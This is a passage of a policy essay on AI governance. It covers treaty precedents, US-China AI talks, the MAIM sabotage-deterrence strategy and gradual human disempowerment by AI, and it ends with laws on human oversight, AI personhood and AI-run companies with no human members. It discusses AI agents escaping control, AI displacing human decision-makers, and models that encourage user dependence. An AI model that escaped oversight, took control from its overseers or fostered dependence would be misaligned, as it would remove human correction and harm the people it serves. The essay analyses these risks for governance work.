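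The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax accidentally released from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia admitted the truth only in 1992, after defectors had described the programme. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty. Soviet cheating didn't decide the Cold War, partly because the United States still had nuclear weapons. If a rival secretly built a superintelligence, the United States would have no such substitute. But a large data centre is easier to find than a laboratory that grows anthrax.

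The Montreal Protocol of 1987, a highly successful treaty, required countries to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has joined. The danger was well understood, and a few companies made most of these chemicals and could switch to substitutes. The United States expected to gain from cutting its own use even if other countries did not cut theirs. Richer countries paid poorer ones to change, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. When scientists detected a rise in emissions of one banned gas in 2018, they traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell after a crackdown. Ordinary AI could replace superintelligence in many uses, but a government that wants to overpower its rivals will not consider it a substitute.

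Limits on editing human embryos have mostly held without a worldwide treaty. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis et al., 2020) found that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and that none expressly allowed it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court sent him to prison the next year. His case shows that states may enforce a limit against their own researchers, but that punishment can come after the forbidden thing exists. Countries give up little by holding back here, because an edited child would give them no advantage for decades, if ever. Barnett and colleagues make the same point about human cloning, and it is a fair reason not to expect AI limits to hold as easily.

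These five cases are a small and selective sample. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties and combined the results of the 82 that used stronger methods. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on human rights, the environment, security and other subjects mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed able to make treaties more effective. Countries choose which treaties to sign, so part of the pattern may reflect those choices rather than the treaties' effects. The findings still count against an AI treaty that consists only of promises. They are more encouraging for one that rewards compliance with access to chips and punishes violations by withdrawing it, since it would work somewhat like a trade agreement.

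### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI but not to limit its development. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping approved a safety channel at the White House in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that a new bilateral dialogue would meet by November.

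Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the channel to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The channel would also let them alert each other to serious incidents. Such alerts might prevent one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for an attack by the other, a realistic danger after the summer's incidents.

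When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Xi and President Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both understandings cover only how armed forces use AI, so a company could train a far more powerful model without breaking either. The word "major" also leaves room for autonomous drones in smaller operations.

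China says it wants more cooperation on AI. In 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for this purpose. At the Shenzhen summit, Xi asked Trump to work with him to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to China's state news agency, quoted by Rediff. Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), but said afterwards that he and Xi would create some joint safety mechanisms, TVN24 reports.

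Xi's statements are weak evidence that China would accept a halt. China can call for cooperation without giving anything up while Washington refuses it, and it also wants the chip controls lifted. But the statements weaken the claim that talks are pointless because Beijing will never discuss limits. An American offer to restrain both countries would test whether Xi meant what he said, but Trump has not made one. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, who thinks the two governments may start with easier subjects such as farm trade to build trust. The two governments expect to meet again in Miami in December.

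The exchange on testing could matter more than it seems, because shared evidence of models escaping control is one way to convince both governments of the danger. In the game above, restraint became possible only once both believed in that danger.

### Deterrence instead of a treaty

Hendrycks wrote with Eric Schmidt, who once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They doubt that states would keep a promise to halt AI development. Armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, and without good verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They also reject an American project to build superintelligence first, because they expect that China would respond before it succeeded.

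*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes an alternative called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), modelled on nuclear deterrence. A state that tried to gain complete dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They could begin with spying, then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail. If that was not enough, they could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply, and finally missile strikes. A state could bury its data centre, but construction would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in.

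This plan is attractive because it doesn't require governments to trust each other. Each acts out of fear of its rival, the same fear that makes treaties difficult. The plan also answers the objection that restraint leaves a country defenceless, because a country that slowed its own developers could still threaten its rival's.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence in some circumstances but identifies serious limits. Sabotage could lead to war, and it would probably slow progress rather than stop it permanently. If companies learned to protect their projects well from hackers, missile strikes would be the only threat left, which would make the situation dangerously unstable.

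Deterrence also requires knowing when to act, and AI research has no threshold as easy to recognise as a nuclear explosion. A government might wait for certainty and act too late, or attack early and destroy a data centre that was only serving customers. A missile also can't destroy weights already copied elsewhere or an algorithm that researchers remember. Hendrycks and colleagues described MAIM as the existing situation in 2025, yet American companies have since continued to pursue superintelligence openly, and no overt attack on their data centres is known. Either their rivals do not consider the projects threatening enough, or the threat of sabotage is weaker than Hendrycks and colleagues assumed.

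The plan also needs agreements between states. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear which acts would provoke which response, to build data centres far from cities, and to let rivals check that a site is not training a dangerous model. They also suggest formal agreements not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. Domestic law would have to impose most of these duties, since private companies own the data centres.

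## Whether laws on development prevent a gradual loss of human control

Humans could gradually lose control to AI even if every state strictly limited AI development, every developer obeyed, every model passed its safety tests, and no AI system ever resisted its users. Companies could still replace their staff with AI because it is cheaper, voters could ask it whom to vote for, and ministers could let it draft their laws. After some decades, people might still own the companies and hold the elections but have no practical way to change how either develops. AI would then have displaced humans as the dominant species.

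*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known account of how humans could gradually lose control. David Krueger, who now runs Evitable, is a co-author.

### How people could lose control without a rebellion

Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also can't run without people, so whoever is in charge has to keep people alive, reasonably healthy and somewhat cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues suspect the second reason matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived under systems that could run without them.

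In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies grow and ship coffee because people earn wages and spend part of them on coffee. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose their wages and much of their influence over what companies produce. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose to a competitor that doesn't. People may get little warning, because in a simplified model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages first rise with automation and then collapse before machines can do every task.

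Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Many states extended schooling and political rights partly because they wanted skilled workers and a motivated army. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies and had automated its police could ignore its citizens at much less risk.

Culture depends on people too. Until now, ideas could spread only through human minds, so a belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to disappear with them. AI can create and pass on ideas by itself. A harmless early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and even models from other companies could reproduce the personality after a few lines of prompting.

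A loss of human control in one area makes control in the others harder to defend. If wages disappear, the government can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people then depend on the state for money while the state no longer depends on their work or taxes. If the government restricts manipulative AI media, it gains power over what citizens see. Companies that profit from automation can spend those profits lobbying for more automation.

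People might become richer throughout a gradual loss of control. Suppose people control 99% of all wealth and their wealth grows by 5% a year, while the 1% that AI systems control grows by 20% a year. After 35 years, AI systems would control more than half of all wealth, although people would be over five times as rich as at the start. After 50 years, people would control about 11%. These growth rates are invented, but they show how voters might not object in time because they are still getting richer. In a harsher scenario, AI-run industries outbid people for land and energy until many people can no longer afford necessities.

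Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how likely a gradual loss of human control is. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who saw a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to human extinction, most likely between 2030 and 2040. His estimate is one person's judgement and is far above the median answer in the AI Impacts survey.

### Evidence from AI users

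*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for early signs of a gradual loss of human control in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. It used automated analysis to find conversations that might lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of seriously false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Some users asked Claude to write every message to a romantic partner and apparently sent the messages unchanged, which a few later regretted.

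Moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may reflect a change in which users send feedback. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Companies train models partly on such ratings, so competition for satisfied users could lead them to build models that encourage dependence.

This is weak evidence about displacement. The study covers one company's consumer product, two of its four authors work for that company, and the other two helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*. It also measures individuals, who can stop using a chatbot at any time, whereas a ministry that has dismissed its experts can't quickly get them back. For institutions, *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much AI systems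 spend without supervision. A legislature could require companies to report the last two long before it agreed on any limits.

### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the theory includes only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so a society would not slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. In the 2026 midterm elections, voters passed dozens of measures against data centres when AI had replaced only a small part of human work, which supports his view. But opposition has to succeed while governments still need people. Jedlička also thinks that even the expectation of advanced AI could cause major social conflict.

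Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that culture has so far had to keep people economically productive, and that this constraint would disappear. But he thinks the convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment theory depend on either misaligned AI or a few people concentrating power. If AI systems did what their users wanted, people could ask them how to stay in control and get honest warnings.

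Davidson's objection is strong against a loss of control that nobody notices, but much weaker against one that everybody notices but cannot stop without falling behind rivals. An honest AI might tell a minister that automating the ministry will weaken parliament, and the minister might go ahead because a rival country has already done the same. It also matters whom the system serves. An AI that is loyal to a ministry may protect the ministry's interests against the public's, and a law-abiding one might refuse to help citizens disrupt the institution it works for.

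People might also keep their power as owners and voters without working, as pensioners and shareholders do now, and an AI adviser could invest for them as skilfully as AI systems invest for anyone else. But today's pensioners live under governments that need other people to work. A person with no other income also depends entirely on the state to protect their property, whereas a worker whose savings are stolen can earn more. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs.

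The British monarchy is a closer parallel to a gradual loss of human control. Tax officials and judges still act in the king's name, though he decides almost nothing they do. But it is poor evidence that rulers can lose power gradually and without force, because Parliament's side executed one king in 1649 and drove out another in 1688.

A few owners of obedient AI could rule everyone else, but that would be human tyranny rather than displacement. The owners would stay in control only while they could overrule their AI systems without ruinous consequences. An owner who can reject an AI system's investment advice and merely earn less is still in control, but if rejecting an AI system's advice would bankrupt the owner or leave a country defenceless, the owner has control only in name. Gradual loss of control is therefore a real route to displacement, but extreme inequality among humans could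 come first, and might last.

### Which development rules would still help

Safety tests before release would do almost nothing to prevent a gradual loss of human control. An obedient accounting model would pass them, however many accountants it replaced. Under California's SB 53, a catastrophic risk has to involve a single incident. The EU's Code of Practice covers whether people can still direct, modify or shut down a particular model, and in this scenario they can. The danger comes from the combined effect of millions of individually harmless uses, which no tester can find by examining one model.

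A ban on superintelligence would help more, because companies and governments would still need people for any important work that people did better than AI. But humans could gradually lose control without superintelligence if AI were better value than people in most jobs. Many specialised systems, none of which met the legal definition of superintelligence, could together run most of an economy. MIRI's proposed limit on training would keep new models below today's frontier, but companies could keep installing existing ones.

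Pacing gives schools, courts and tax systems time to adapt, but some versions could speed up the handover to AI. The AI Futures Project's simplest option would move all of a company's compute to running finished models, and another would reserve at least 70% of its compute for outside customers. Either could make AI cheaper and more plentiful for the businesses and ministries that are replacing people. That may be worth accepting if a takeover is the main danger. A legislature that also feared a gradual loss of control would have to limit how people use AI as well as how companies develop it.

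### Requiring human decision-makers

Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, limit AI's autonomy in particular fields and restrict what it may own. They expect these measures to serve "mostly as stopgaps", because the more profit a rule prevents, the harder companies will try to get around it. If only one country adopted such rules, it might also fall behind others.

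A few weaker rules already exist. Since 2018, EU data protection law has given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that seriously affect them. The AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, including some that assist judges, but not before December 2027. Colorado Politics' *AI's rapid growth spurs regulatory reaction in Colorado* (2026) describes a state bill that lets consumers request "meaningful human review" of a harmful decision. The National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) reports that Colorado has replaced its 2024 AI law with a narrower one on such decisions. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, which gives companies a reason to supervise such systems.

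These rules protect individuals in particular cases but would not stop a government from letting AI set its policies. The armed forces face even fewer binding laws. A US Defense Department directive revised in 2023 called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the department can rewrite its own directives. The understanding between Trump and Xi that humans should take part in military decisions is not a statute either.

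A requirement for human approval can also become meaningless. An official who must approve 400 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a speculative scenario, set around 2049, in which elections continue but representatives ratify what algorithms recommend. A stricter law could limit the number of cases per official and require officials to record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. It could also require each agency to work without AI for a few days a year, which would be expensive but would show whether people could still do the work themselves.

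### Statutes that deny AI legal personhood

A legal person can own property, make contracts and sue. Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems these rights as a safety measure, but several American states have denied them legal personhood, starting with Idaho in 2022. According to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), the Idaho bill's sponsor warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves, and brothels staffed by robots. Tennessee's sponsors raised a concern closer to the loss of human control. The Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites companies that had appointed machines as chief executives.

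The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) surveys these laws and bills. FastDemocracy records that Tennessee enacted its law, and LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) tracks Oklahoma's bill.

| State | Status | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | In force since 2022 | AI, animals, objects and environmental elements may not receive personhood |
| North Dakota | Enacted in 2023 | AI is not a legal person |
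| Utah | In force since May 2024 | Public bodies may not grant or recognise personhood for AI and ten other categories |
| Tennessee | Became law in April 2026 | "Person" in state law excludes AI, software and machines |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026; no enactment on record | AI may not receive personhood |
| Ohio | Pending in June 2026 | AI is not sentient and may not obtain personhood |
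| Missouri, South Carolina, Washington | Pending in June 2026 | Much the same list as Utah's |

The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged Utah's law in court, arguing that it breaches the separation of powers. The case was still undecided in June.

The statutes have some value, because if an AI system can't own a bank account, the money it manages must belong to a person or company that the state can tax and sue. But an AI system could direct a great deal of money without owning any, much as a fund manager does. Utah's law binds courts, legislative bodies and agencies with rule-making powers, and doesn't mention companies that AI runs, according to the text in AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024). Counsel Stack's *Idaho Statutes § 5-346* shows that Idaho's law expressly preserves the legal status of companies that the state recognised before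 July 2022. Ohio's bill may go further. BeInCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that it would bar AI from owning property or directly managing employees.

### Companies without human members

Companies are legal persons, which suggests a way around these statutes. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described how an AI system might control an American limited liability company. A person founds the company, writes an agreement that binds it to carry out the system's decisions, and then resigns as its only member (the legal term for an owner). The company can still own property and sign contracts, but no human is left to overrule the AI.

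Vanderbilt Law School's *With AI-Managed Corporations on the Horizon* claims that the legal framework for "zero-member LLCs", companies with no owners, already exists. This is doubtful as a general claim, because in Delaware, for example, an LLC that loses its last member generally dissolves unless someone continues it or joins within 90 days. Legislatures could close any such gap by requiring at least one human owner or director.

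A company whose human director signs whatever the AI proposes would be much harder to deal with, and one person could do this for 1,000 companies. A useful law would therefore have to regulate who controls a company as well as who its members are. It could limit how many companies one person may direct, make directors personally liable for decisions they did not examine, and cap what an AI system may spend without approval. Owners could still register their companies in a more permissive country, so the law would also have to cover foreign companies that do business at home.

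In a 2023 *Science* article summarised on the Vanderbilt page, the legal scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay propose controlling AI agents by placing them inside companies that must obey human law. The state could then track what the agents do and influence how they do it. This is a good argument for registering AI agents under a responsible company, but that company could still have human members.

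### Whether a legislature would keep these laws

Laws on the use and ownership of AI would have to last for as long as AI could replace people, but legislators may have less reason to keep them over time. In 2024, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, which gave Congress a strong reason to want people in work. If taxes on AI later supplied 60% of revenue, and a rule requiring human decision-makers reduced those receipts by a tenth, keeping the rule would cost the government 6% of its revenue every year.

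Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to rentier states, which live largely on oil and so depend less on their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments must pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. It overstates the case by claiming that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty. Many Saudis live comfortably but have little say in how the state is run, which is closer to what a rich, automated country might become. Norway also earns a great deal from oil, but it was a democracy before it found the oil and remains one. It also still needs its people's work and taxes. Norway's example supports passing these laws early, though it can't show what would happen in a country that no longer needed its workers.

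Industry may influence legislators well before then. When Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's frontier AI law in July 2026, he said many in Congress were "captive to special interests" that profit from the lack of regulation, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Pritzker is a Democrat criticising a Republican Congress, but the industry's campaign spending makes the charge plausible. Legislators may also come to rely on AI. Sharma and colleagues note that members of the British House of Commons already seem to use it to write speeches. A member who could no longer judge a bill without AI would struggle to tell whether an amendment weakened human control.

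The Regulatory Review proposes that statutes on AI personhood expire unless legislators renew them, perhaps after ten years, because scientists might find that AI systems have inner experiences. An expiry date is sensible if the main danger is a mistake about consciousness. It is risky for a law meant to keep people in control, because the legislature would depend more on AI by the time of the renewal vote than it does now. A constitutional amendment would last longer, but in the United States it needs two-thirds of each house of Congress and the approval of 38 states, and a badly written one would be very hard to correct.

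Rules that reserve the jobs of judge, police officer and soldier for people could make their own repeal somewhat less likely, because a government that needs people's cooperation has a reason to respect their wishes. Each exemption would weaken this effect. If a legislature let machines replace border guards one year and tax inspectors the next, the government would need fewer people's cooperation by the time the legislature voted on replacing judges.
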